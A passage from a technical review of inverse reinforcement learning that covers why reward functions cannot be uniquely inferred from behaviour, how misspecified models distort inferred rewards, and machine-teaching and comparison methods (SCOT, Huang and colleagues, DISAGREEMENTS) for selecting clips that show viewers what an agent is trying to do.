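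The ambiguity does not always matter. Skalse and colleagues argue that a method is good enough if every reward function it might return gives the right answer for the intended use. Any of the four functions in the table above can be used to predict an optimal agent's route in the same corridor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The project's success does not depend on having found the travellers' true reasons for choosing their routes.

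### Theory from economics and from 2025 and 2026

Economists met the same problem when inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in a fixed environment with a known discount factor, choice probabilities determine the reward only up to a state-dependent potential.

Newer work mostly extends this limit to larger settings or finds ways to work within it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in very general state and action spaces, the observer can recover the reward only up to shaping and changes in places the agent has no chance of reaching. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces exact recovery with the weaker goal of finding a reward that leads players to respond to one another in approximately the same way. Even this can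 be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) takes another approach, adding a convention that only one reward function in the set satisfies. The answer is then unique, but it depends partly on the convention. In the corridor, a rule that all moves before the last earn nothing would turn a true reward of −1 per step into a reward of 9 for the coin. A reader who did not know about the rule might take this answer as evidence that the agent was after coins.

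### A second environment or discount factor

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can often identify a reward function from two sets of observations when one is not enough. They consider agents rewarded during training for randomness as well as success, like the driving policies that Huang and colleagues used to find critical states. If two such agents have the same reward function but different environments or discount factors, their exact policies typically determine the reward up to a constant. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping, the observer still can't identify the true reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same wrong reward.

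In the corridor, for example, an agent that receives −1 per step behaves as if the coin were worth 9 when its discount factor is 0.9, but only 1 when its discount factor is 0.5. No single value for the coin fits both cases, so an observer who saw both agents could reject the coin reward. If the agents are Boltzmann-rational with β at 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the agent with −1 per step mistakenly turns back on 32% of its visits to cell 4, while an agent that receives 10 for the coin does so less than 0.1% of the time.

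*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents, and to pairs that share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh consider an observer who can place the agent in any environment. They call uncertainty about the reward function's scale and constants "representational" and regard it as superficial. They call the rest "experimental", and the observer can remove it by choosing environments well. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

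These results hold only if the agent acts well, by its own reward function, in each environment. A person may adapt to a new road layout, but a neural network trained in one maze may fail in another, and those failures would be poor evidence about its reward function. Varying the discount factor would normally require training a second agent on the same reward function, which a developer could usually do only if they already had the function.

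### How far a few clips fall short

The exact results require the probability of every action in every state, which five clips can't provide. Suppose each clip shows a Boltzmann-rational agent visiting cell 4 once. With the coin reward, the agent turns back on 13% of visits, so the chance of seeing no mistake in five clips is about 50%. With the penalty for moves left, it turns back on 27% of visits, and the chance is about 21%. Five clips without a mistake would therefore be only weak evidence for the coin reward.

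Selecting clips makes such frequencies even harder to use. The theorems about trajectories assume that the observer sees each trajectory as often as it occurs, and HIGHLIGHTS clips do not meet that assumption. If the developer has switched off all randomness after training, the clips also contain no occasional mistakes that would help the observer judge how much each choice matters.

To infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, a viewer also has to know the discount factor, the effects of each action and how the agent turns its rewards into choices. An agent that ignores a distant coin might discount the future heavily or receive little reward for the coin. More clips of the same behaviour would not help the viewer tell which explanation is correct.

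### Separating reward from rationality

So far we have assumed that the agent is optimal or noisily optimal, and that the observer knows which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop these assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

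The corridor agent could be perfectly maximising a reward of 10 for the coin. It could equally be perfectly minimising a reward of −10, because minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative. Or it could have no reward function and just a fixed habit of moving right. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

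Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. Moving the coin would expose a simple habit of going right. But the minimiser could have a longer list of habits that covers every position of the coin, and it would then behave the same way as the maximiser everywhere.

In most of science, people would deal with such alternatives by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They argue that this does not pick out the right pair:

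1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by running one on the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a program needs only a few more lines to describe a planner that follows it by habit. Another short addition gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest.
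3. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it much longer.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that do not come from watching behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

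The third step is the weakest, because a realistic account could be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce such complicated behaviour. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists every event in history, yet few scientists think this makes simplicity useless. However, these objections don't rule out the minimiser. It only adds two minus signs to the true account, which hardly lengthens it, so simplicity gives little reason to reject it.

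*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions, so the choice between them can't matter in practice. A passenger who only wants to predict what a self-driving car will do can likewise ignore the difference between the maximiser and the minimiser. Someone who wants to train another agent on the inferred reward can't ignore it, because an ordinary training program would maximise that reward. Given the minimiser's reward of −10 for the coin, the new agent would avoid the coin.

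Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with people, whose planners nobody can inspect. With a trained program, a developer can read in the code that the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, which rules out the possibility that it is perfectly minimising its reward. But the code does not show how accurate the Q-values are, so the same behaviour could still come from different reward functions combined with different errors in the Q-values.

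For example, in some clips, Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agent turns back at the water. The agent may have a badly set penalty in its reward function and accurately estimate its chance of getting across, or it may have the standard reward and badly underestimate that chance.

### What happens when the assumed model is wrong

An observer must assume some model of how the agent chooses, and the model will usually be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. An error in β, which sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions, only changes the scale of the inferred reward. An agent with a β of 2 and a reward of 5 for the coin behaves exactly like one with a β of 1 and a reward of 10.

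Errors in the discount factor can be much more damaging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two have almost nothing in common.

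This happens because shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. For example, a room might give a reward of −9,000 on entry and 10,000 on the next move. At a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward is worth 9,000 on entry, so the two cancel. An observer who assumes 0.9 could add both to the inferred reward function without changing how well the function fits the agent's behaviour. If the agent's real discount factor is 0.91, the second reward is worth 9,100 on entry. The inferred function would then contain a net gain of 100 for entering the room, ten times the reward for the coin, even though the agent never had any reason to pursue it.

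A similar problem arises when the observer is slightly wrong about what actions do. If the observer thinks the door opens on half of attempts but it actually opens on 51%, a reward of 10,000 for opening and a loss of 10,000 for failing average 200 per attempt instead of zero. Skalse and Abate also show that, for a wide range of models, small errors in measuring the policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

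These are worst cases. An algorithm that considers only simple or moderate rewards would never return a room with a fee of 9,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is still among them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. Learning the model from data along with the reward is difficult. Shah and colleagues tried to do this in separate steps and met significant practical problems.

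The same paper cites work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options the agent has, an error that can be catastrophic. Viewers of the Frogger clips could easily make this mistake. If they did not realise that the frog can't stay still, they might conclude that it was choosing to approach the cars.

### Three meanings of "the agent's objective"

Skalse and Abate point out that whether an inferred reward function is acceptable depends on why it is being inferred. Any function that produces good copies of an agent's behaviour is enough for imitation, but a function used to understand the agent's intentions must match them. When the agent is a trained program, "what it is trying to do" also has more than one meaning.

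Suppose a developer trains an agent in the corridor with a reward of 10 for the coin, and always puts the coin in cell 5. During training, a policy that looks for the coin and a policy that heads for the right-hand end earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either. If it learned to head for the end, it would walk away from a coin placed behind it.

| Meaning | Answer for this agent | Where to look for the answer |
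|---|---|---|
| The reward used in training | 10 for the coin | The training program |
| The aim the trained policy acts on | Reaching the right-hand end | Its behaviour when the coin and the end are in different places |
| A reward function that fits its behaviour in the original corridor | 10 for the coin, −1 per step, 0 for everything, and many more | A calculation from its trajectories |

Viewers can easily confuse a reward function that fits the behaviour with the one used in training, or with the goal the agent learned. A reward of −1 per step would explain the straight walk, but the developer may not have trained the agent to hurry, and the agent may not hurry in another maze. A developer who knows that the training reward was for coins also can't conclude that the agent looks for coins.

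The aim a policy acts on is the least definite of the three. A policy might head for the coin in some mazes and the right-hand end in others, or follow habits that serve no single aim. So a claim about its aim is best treated as a prediction of the outcomes the policy will produce when the situation changes.

Researchers who test viewers' understanding have to specify which meaning they are using. In goal identification, viewers have to name the reward function used in training. For the corridor agent, the correct answer would be the coin, so a viewer who had worked out that the agent walks away from a coin behind it would get the question wrong.

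## Selecting examples that teach a viewer the reward function

Many reward functions fit any given set of clips, but some clips rule out far more of them than others. Machine teaching can find such clips. It assumes a teacher who knows some fact, and uses a model of how a learner draws conclusions to select the examples that bring the learner closest to that fact. Here the fact is the agent's reward function, the examples are clips and the learner is the viewer. HIGHLIGHTS instead selects moments because the choice of action there matters to the agent.

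Most of this work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are things a viewer can observe, such as the number of mud tiles a robot crosses:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the amount of one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. The methods also assume that the viewer already knows the features and the effects of every action, and has only the weights to learn.

### Clips as constraints on the weights

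Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every road tile it crosses and m points for every mud tile. The true value of m is 3, but the viewer doesn't know this. On each map, the robot can take a road or a shortcut with one road tile and two mud tiles, where it loses 1 + 2m points.

| Clip | What the robot does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Takes a 4-tile road instead of the shortcut | 4 ≤ 1 + 2m, so m is at least 1.5 |
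| B | Takes the shortcut instead of an 8-tile road | 1 + 2m ≤ 8, so m is at most 3.5 |
| C | Takes a 6-tile road instead of the shortcut | 6 ≤ 1 + 2m, so m is at least 2.5 |

After clip A, the viewer knows that mud carries a penalty, but the robot might still avoid it no matter what. Clip B narrows m to between 1.5 and 3.5, and clip C narrows it to between 2.5 and 3.5. Clip A is now redundant, because it shows only that m is at least 1.5, and clip C shows that m is at least 2.5. A summary with room for only two clips should therefore contain B and C.

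With more features, each choice in a clip gives a constraint of the same kind:

w · (μ(chosen) − μ(alternative)) ≥ 0

Here μ lists the total amount of each feature that follows from a choice, with later amounts discounted if the agent discounts them. In clip C, the features are the numbers of road tiles and mud tiles, in that order, so μ is (6, 0) for the road and (1, 2) for the shortcut. The weights are (−1, −m), so the constraint is −5 + 2m ≥ 0, which again gives m ≥ 2.5.

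Fixing the cost of a road tile at 1 removes the ambiguity of scale and excludes the reward function that gives 0 for everything.

### SCOT

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SCOT, short for Set Cover Optimal Teaching. It starts from the true reward function and a model of the environment:

1. It computes the optimal policy and the values of μ for every state and action.
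2. It writes down the constraints that the whole policy implies. Together they define the policy's behavioural equivalence class.
3. It removes the redundant constraints, using linear programming.
4. It generates trajectories from each possible starting state and records which of the remaining constraints each one implies.
5. It selects the trajectory that covers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeats this until none are left.

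If the robot's three maps were the whole environment, step 3 would leave only the constraints m ≥ 2.5 and m ≤ 3.5. Clips B and C would cover one each. A longer trip in which the robot met both situations would cover both constraints, so SCOT would select that trip and stop.

Greedy selection, which picks the best trajectory at each step, does not always produce the smallest possible set. Brown and Niekum give its approximation factor as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This normally means that the chosen trajectories cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of the same size.

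SCOT requires only that a learner who plans with the inferred weights collect as much true reward as the teacher, so the learner need not infer the exact weights. Any m between 2.5 and 3.5 passes this test on the robot's three maps, but a value in that range can still predict the wrong route on another map. Suppose a new map has a 12-tile road and a shortcut with one road tile and four mud tiles. For the robot, the total penalty is 12 on the road and 13 on the shortcut, so it takes the road. A viewer who inferred an m of 2.6 would calculate a penalty of 11.4 for the shortcut and expect the robot to take it.

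An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes repeatedly adds the trajectory that most reduces the volume of the set of possible reward functions, and estimates that volume by testing random points. It can stop too soon, because a set with zero volume can still contain infinitely many reward functions. If mud and gravel have separate penalties and the robot is equally willing to cross two mud tiles or three gravel tiles, examples of both choices show that two mud tiles carry the same total penalty as three gravel tiles. The remaining pairs of penalties then lie on a line, which has no area.

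Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random grid worlds with 81 cells and eight features. Each example was a single state and action. Even with ten million random points, the earlier algorithm selected only 8.5 examples on average, and a program that learned from them chose the wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT selected 17.2 examples on average and reduced the errors to 0.7% of states. It took about one second per grid world, while the earlier algorithm took almost three hours.

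A learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can also learn from what is missing. Suppose a viewer sees only clip C. If the clip is a random sample of the robot's behaviour, m could be anything above 2.5. But a viewer who trusts the teacher might conclude that the robot never takes the shortcut, because the teacher would otherwise have shown a clip like B. Brown and Niekum wrote a program that learns in this way, favouring reward functions under which the examples look both optimal and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, the program learned more from SCOT's examples than a standard program did. A viewer who reasoned this way from a poor selection would draw false conclusions.

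### Viewers who compare routes only roughly

SCOT is designed for a learner that rejects a reward function whenever the agent's behaviour is even slightly suboptimal under it. People can't compare routes that precisely, and Huang and colleagues designed their 2017 method for teaching a car's priorities with that limit in mind.

The method models the viewer with Bayes' rule. The viewer starts with many candidate sets of reward weights, θ, and after each clip multiplies the probability of each candidate by P(clip | θ), the probability the viewer would give the clip if the car were optimising θ. The method adds driving situations one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the probability of the true weights. It stops when no situation increases that probability, or after ten clips.

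For an exact viewer, P(clip | θ) is 1 if the car's trajectory is optimal under θ and 0 otherwise. An approximate viewer uses the distance d between the trajectory in the clip and the optimal trajectory under θ. Huang and colleagues tried two rules for using this distance. Under a threshold rule, the viewer keeps θ if d is at most a limit τ and discards it otherwise. Under a gradual rule, the viewer multiplies the probability of θ by e^(−λd), which never rules out a candidate completely.

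Clip C shows the difference this makes, with distance measured in points of reward. If m were 2.2, the shortcut would lose 5.4 points, so the 6-tile road would be 0.6 points worse than the best route. An exact viewer therefore rejects 2.2. A viewer with a threshold of 1 ignores this difference and rejects only values below 2. Under the gradual rule with λ = 1, the viewer multiplies the probability of m = 2.2 by 0.55 and that of m = 1 by 0.05.

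Huang and colleagues also measured distance in two other ways. One was the average physical distance between the two trajectories. The other was zero if the trajectories used the same strategy, such as merging behind another car, and infinite otherwise. The threshold and gradual rules give the same result with this last measure, so there were five approximate models in all.

### The driving experiments

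The simulated car drove on a three-lane highway with one other car. Its reward function had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning and distance from its goal. Huang and colleagues chose weights that made the car fairly unconcerned about keeping its distance. They generated 21,216 situations and sorted them into four types, each with two strategies:

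| Situation | Strategies |
|---|---|
| The car must merge into a lane with another car in it | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| There is another car ahead | Stay behind it, or change lanes to pass |
| Another car is following closely | Speed up, or change lanes |
| The other car is not in the way | Drive on, or change lanes freely |

For the exact viewer, the method selected a single clip. In the situation the clip showed, every candidate set of weights produced an at least slightly different trajectory, so one clip ruled out all the wrong ones. In simulations, an exact viewer learned the right weights from every sequence of clips that Huang and colleagues tried, including a random one. Selecting clips carefully would therefore have little benefit if people were exact viewers.

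The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who could say at the end what the car's possible goals had been. Each person watched clips selected with either the exact model or one of the five approximate ones. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style. Their score for each answer was their confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong.

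People scored highest with clips selected by the threshold rule and physical distance, significantly higher than with the exact model's single clip (p = 0.025). With most of the other approximate models, they scored little better than with the exact one. The number of clips did not explain the difference, as it had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03). However, Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the results, which makes its advantage look more certain than it is.

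A further 33 people, 28 of whom passed the same check, watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations. People shown the best model's clips scored higher than this group, but not significantly so (p = 0.23). The researchers looked for the reason and found that people did well on a test if they had seen the car use the same strategy in a clip. Those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car cut in front of others tended to expect it always to cut in. The balance of clips for and against a strategy correlated strongly with scores on the matching test (r = 0.83).

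An ideal learner would not make this mistake. Once it knew how the car weighed speed against distance, it could work out that the car would drop back when the gap was too small, even if no clip had shown this. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy what they have seen, or may guess the strategy first and then the details. People might also have assumed that the clips were a complete guide to the car's behaviour, as Brown and Niekum's second program would, and so concluded that it never used the missing strategy.

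The researchers therefore changed the method so that it first selects clips by their effect on the viewer's belief, then adds more until every strategy appears. They tested it on another 63 people and kept the data from 53. Half the design was a control in which the clips covered every strategy but were otherwise chosen at random.

| Clips compared with random situations | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best model | 0.23 |
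| Random clips covering every strategy | 0.159 |
| Best model, covering every strategy | 0.049 |

Only the combination beat random situations, and by a narrow margin. The researchers note that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for even two comparisons. The strong correlation is better evidence that people need to see each kind of behaviour than the final comparison is evidence that the full method works.

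### Viewers who copy similar cases

If viewers don't infer rewards at all, even a good model of approximate inference will select the wrong clips. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared a viewer who infers rewards with one who copies the agent's behaviour by imitation learning.

For the viewer who infers rewards, they modified SCOT to select a fixed number of examples. For the viewer who copies, they repeatedly added the state and action that would leave the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. They then gave both kinds of summary to programs that inferred rewards and to programs that copied.

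The simulations covered a random grid world, a small version of Pac-Man with one pellet and one ghost, and an HIV simulator in which the agent decides whether to give a patient either, both or neither of two drugs. The program that inferred rewards predicted actions more accurately in the grid world, while the program that learned by copying did so in the other two. In nearly every case, each program did much better with examples selected for its own way of learning. One exception was in Pac-Man, where the program that inferred rewards did about as well with examples selected for copying.

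Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people in the grid world and the HIV simulator. They left out Pac-Man because people would already have expectations about it, and disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements. In the grid world, the agent moved over tiles whose colours determined its reward. In the HIV simulator, participants saw the patient's measurements as bar charts, each labelled with the agent's choice of treatment. Everyone predicted the agent's action in nine new states, chosen so that the two programs would differ clearly on them.

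| Domain | Examples selected for | Copying program | Program inferring rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV simulator | Inferring rewards | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid world | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid world | Inferring rewards | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would give 25% in the HIV simulator and 20% in the grid world.

In the HIV simulator, 78% of participants described some form of copying when asked how they had made their predictions, such as looking for a patient with similar blood tests. Only one participant described anything like inferring a goal. Participants were significantly more accurate with the examples selected for copying, as the simulations had predicted.

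In the grid world, 27% of participants seemed to infer rewards, including one who decided that the agent was always heading for a blue square and predicted the simplest path to one. Another 15% seemed to copy, and the remaining answers were too vague to classify. People who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, though, and people who worked out the goal may have been paying more attention. The choice of examples made no significant difference, even among those who inferred rewards.

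Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy the agent's behaviour when a domain is unfamiliar. Someone who can't predict what a drug will do to six blood measurements has little chance of working out what the agent is trying to achieve with it, whereas the effect of moving one tile to the left is obvious. But the two tasks also differed in their displays and numbers of examples, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

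The grid world also exposed a problem with assuming that viewers know the features. Participants were told that the agent took only tile colours into account, yet some thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. SCOT selects examples to determine the colours' weights, but it does nothing to rule out explanations based on features outside its list.

### Clips that contradict what the viewer expects

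Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted SCOT to people using ideas from human teaching. They found that people performed better with simple clips that made patterns easy to spot. They also tried *scaffolding* (starting with easy material and building on it), but this did not lead to significant gains.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same researchers looked at the alternatives a viewer has in mind. A clip is informative only when compared with something else the agent might have done. SCOT generates these alternatives by changing one action and then letting the agent follow its own policy again. These are easy to compute, but they include routes that nobody would expect, such as one where a robot avoids some mud and then drives through it.

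Their example is a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking a step. The viewer first sees it take two extra steps to avoid mud, and learns that the mud penalty is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. On a later map, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. The viewer may well expect the robot to go round again, but it drives straight through. This clip is informative because it contradicts that expectation, and it shows that the mud penalty is no larger than the penalty for four steps. The single-action method never includes the full detour among its alternatives.

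Lee and colleagues' algorithm selects clips by predicting these expectations:

1. It takes a sample of the reward functions that the viewer might currently believe.
2. For every possible clip, it works out the route the viewer would expect under each of them.
3. It compares each expected route with the robot's actual one, which gives a constraint on the weights.
4. It shows the clip whose constraints rule out the largest share of the reward functions the viewer might believe.
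5. It updates the viewer's supposed beliefs and starts again, until no clip would add anything.

They also tested scaffolding, in which early clips concerned only some of the features. The robot could recharge its battery as well as avoid mud, so a viewer might learn first about mud and steps, then about recharging and steps, then about all three. Scaffolding had no detectable effect. Selecting clips based on the viewer's expectations improved predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones.

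### Tests and feedback between clips

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, suggest that the clips in the earlier study moved on too quickly from the basic ideas. The algorithm updated its model of the viewer as though every clip had succeeded, and had no way of finding out when one had not. Their new method tests viewers along the way:

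1. It shows a few clips about one aspect of the reward function, such as the cost of mud.
2. It asks the viewer to predict the robot's route on a new map.
3. If the answer is wrong, it shows the correct route, another clip about the same misunderstanding, and another test.
4. If the viewer fails again, it continues with tests and corrections until the answer is right.
5. It moves on to the next aspect.

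The program keeps a collection of candidate reward functions, each weighted by how likely the viewer is to believe it. After a clip, candidates that fit the clip keep their relative weights, and the others lose more weight the worse they fit. A wrong answer also changes the weights. For example, if the viewer predicts a long detour around mud, the program infers that the viewer overestimates the penalty for crossing it. The program also replaces unlikely candidates with new ones from time to time, whereas Huang and colleagues' method used a fixed set.

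Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed the results of 204, divided equally among three groups. The first group saw only clips, the second also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third received the full method, including further clips and tests after mistakes. Everyone learned about the delivery robot and a harder case, in which an agent could save effort by fetching a skateboard. The researchers told participants which features mattered, but replaced the mud, battery and skateboard with arbitrary shapes and colours so that nobody could guess their value.

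Participants then predicted the agent's route in six new situations for each task. The measure was regret, the reward lost by following the predicted route instead of the best one.

| Group | Average regret | Regret in the skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Clips, tests and answers | 0.29 | – |
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with clips alone (p = 0.027), mostly because of the skateboard task. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups saw the same median number of clips and tests in total, so showing people more does not explain the full method's advantage.

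But the final test asked people to predict routes, which the full-method group had practised during the lessons and the clips-only group had not. Some of the improvement may come from this practice. Lee and colleagues included tests partly because people learn from being tested, so the practice is a legitimate part of the method. However, it means the result is weak evidence of how much the selection of clips contributed.

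The method made no significant difference to how well people thought they understood the agent, or to how useful they found each clip or test. In the skateboard task, the group that took tests without further clips rated the teaching less easy to use (an average of 2.64 out of 5) than the clips-only group did (3.21). Several people in the tests group wanted more clips to clear up their confusion. Telling people they have misunderstood without helping them understand seems to frustrate them.

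### A Bayesian method

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a more recent method in a short paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues' method searches a fixed list of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and takes longer as the list grows. The new method draws candidates from a continuous range, using a faster algorithm for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

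It gives each action a score for how surprising and informative it would be to the viewer:

score = P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, R) over the viewer's candidate rewards R

The method calculates these probabilities by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. If the agent would turn left 90% of the time and the viewer's candidate reward functions give this an average probability of 30%, the score is 3. The score would be 1 if that average were also 90%. The method plans the trajectory with the highest total score, discounting later steps, so it can include ordinary moments that lead to a revealing one.

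As written, the formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an action the agent takes 2% of the time scores 10 if the viewer expects it 0.2% of the time. The method could therefore rank a clip of a rare mistake above one of typical behaviour.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid world with three goals of different value. They report that it improves on their baselines in both the inferred rewards and the policies derived from them, but give no figures in the text. They have not yet tested it on people or compared it with other machine-teaching methods.

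### The teacher must already know the reward function

Machine teaching depends on the assumption, stated in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, that the teacher knows both the true reward function and how the learner learns. The experiments by Huang, Lage and their colleagues show how uncertain the assumption about the learner is when the learner is a person. The assumption about the reward function limits machine teaching to cases where that function is already known.

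A teacher who knows the reward function could tell viewers what it is. But Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that people may struggle to work out an agent's behaviour from a list of weights, especially if there are many features or if some, such as a car's aggressiveness, are hard to define. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot better when examples accompany the numbers. This is a good reason to show clips along with the reward function, but not a reason to withhold it.

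Machine teaching therefore suits a manufacturer that has programmed a car's priorities and wants passengers to understand them, but it is much less suitable for a developer who wants to find out what a trained agent has learned. SCOT takes its clips from the optimal policy for the reward function it is given. If the trained agent behaves differently, perhaps because it learned to head for the end of a corridor instead of a coin, the clips won't show that behaviour.

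Using recordings of the real agent would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the developer of the delivery robot believes that its penalty for mud is 3 points, but faulty training has made it act as though the penalty were 5. It then takes the 8-tile road instead of the shortcut, which implies that m is at least 3.5. A method that selects clips to convince viewers that m is 3 would never choose a clip of this, although it is the clip the developer most needs to see. To find it, the developer would have to check the robot's recorded choices for any that a penalty of 3 can't explain.

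## Finding situations in which agents with different aims act differently

Selecting clips to teach others what an agent has learned requires knowing what it has learned. A developer who doesn't know can look for situations in which the agent's possible aims would lead to different actions. This search is simplest with two agents, because a program can put both in the same state and compare their actions.

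### Comparing two agents

Separate summaries of two good agents can look similar. As Amitai and Amir point out, both agents are likely to treat the same moments, such as a narrow escape, as important and to take the same action there. HIGHLIGHTS would then select similar clips for both, even if they behave differently in the rest of the game. If the clips differ, viewers see how one agent handled a situation but not what the other would have done.

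Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, summarises the two agents together. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the program checks which action the other agent would take.
2. If the actions differ, the program lets the other agent play from that state for a few steps and records what happens.
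3. It then goes back to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue.
4. After ten games, it pairs each recording with what the leader did from the same state, and scores the pair by how far apart the outcomes are.
5. It selects the five pairs with the highest scores, leaving out any that are too similar.
6. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which parts of the game the agents reach.

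To score a pair, the program first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The value V(s) of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. The score is

|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

where s_L and s_D are the states that the leader and the other agent have reached after the same number of steps. Amitai and Amir compare the final states because some disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place.

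Adding the two agents' values together has a drawback when the agents want different things:

| Case | Value of the leader's final state | Value of the other agent's final state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents prefer the leader's outcome | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Each agent prefers its own outcome | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

The method gives a disagreement a high score when both agents' estimates favour the same outcome, so it is good at finding moments where one agent plays worse than the other. If the agents have opposite aims, their estimates can cancel out, and the summary may omit the moment that would reveal those aims.

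To keep the summary varied, the program rejects pairs that start or end in the same state as another pair, and limits how many states two pairs can share. It also rejects a pair if the two agents are back in the same state just before the end.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three Frogger agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, made from the states with the largest gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The other group saw DISAGREEMENTS videos, which show both agents on the same screen. The DISAGREEMENTS group was significantly better at picking the stronger player in all three pairs, including the pair closest in skill (p = 0.018). The HIGHLIGHTS group often misjudged the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs, which made it look indecisive.

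DISAGREEMENTS viewers saw both agents respond to every situation, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers saw each agent in its own situations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the agents together rather than from the selection of clips.

A second experiment, with 45 people, comes closer to testing whether viewers can tell aims apart. The researchers trained three cars with different reward functions. One was rewarded for speed and for keeping its distance from the car ahead, another for keeping its distance from several nearby cars, and the third for speed and for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two cars showed a given trait more strongly. For one pair of cars, they did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show that car only in the right-hand lane. On one question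 about another pair, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. In the DISAGREEMENTS clips, the car rewarded for keeping its distance from the one ahead had an empty lane, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. The researchers left out the third pair because its reward functions were too similar, although that pair would have been the hardest test.

### Comparing an agent's choice with its second choice

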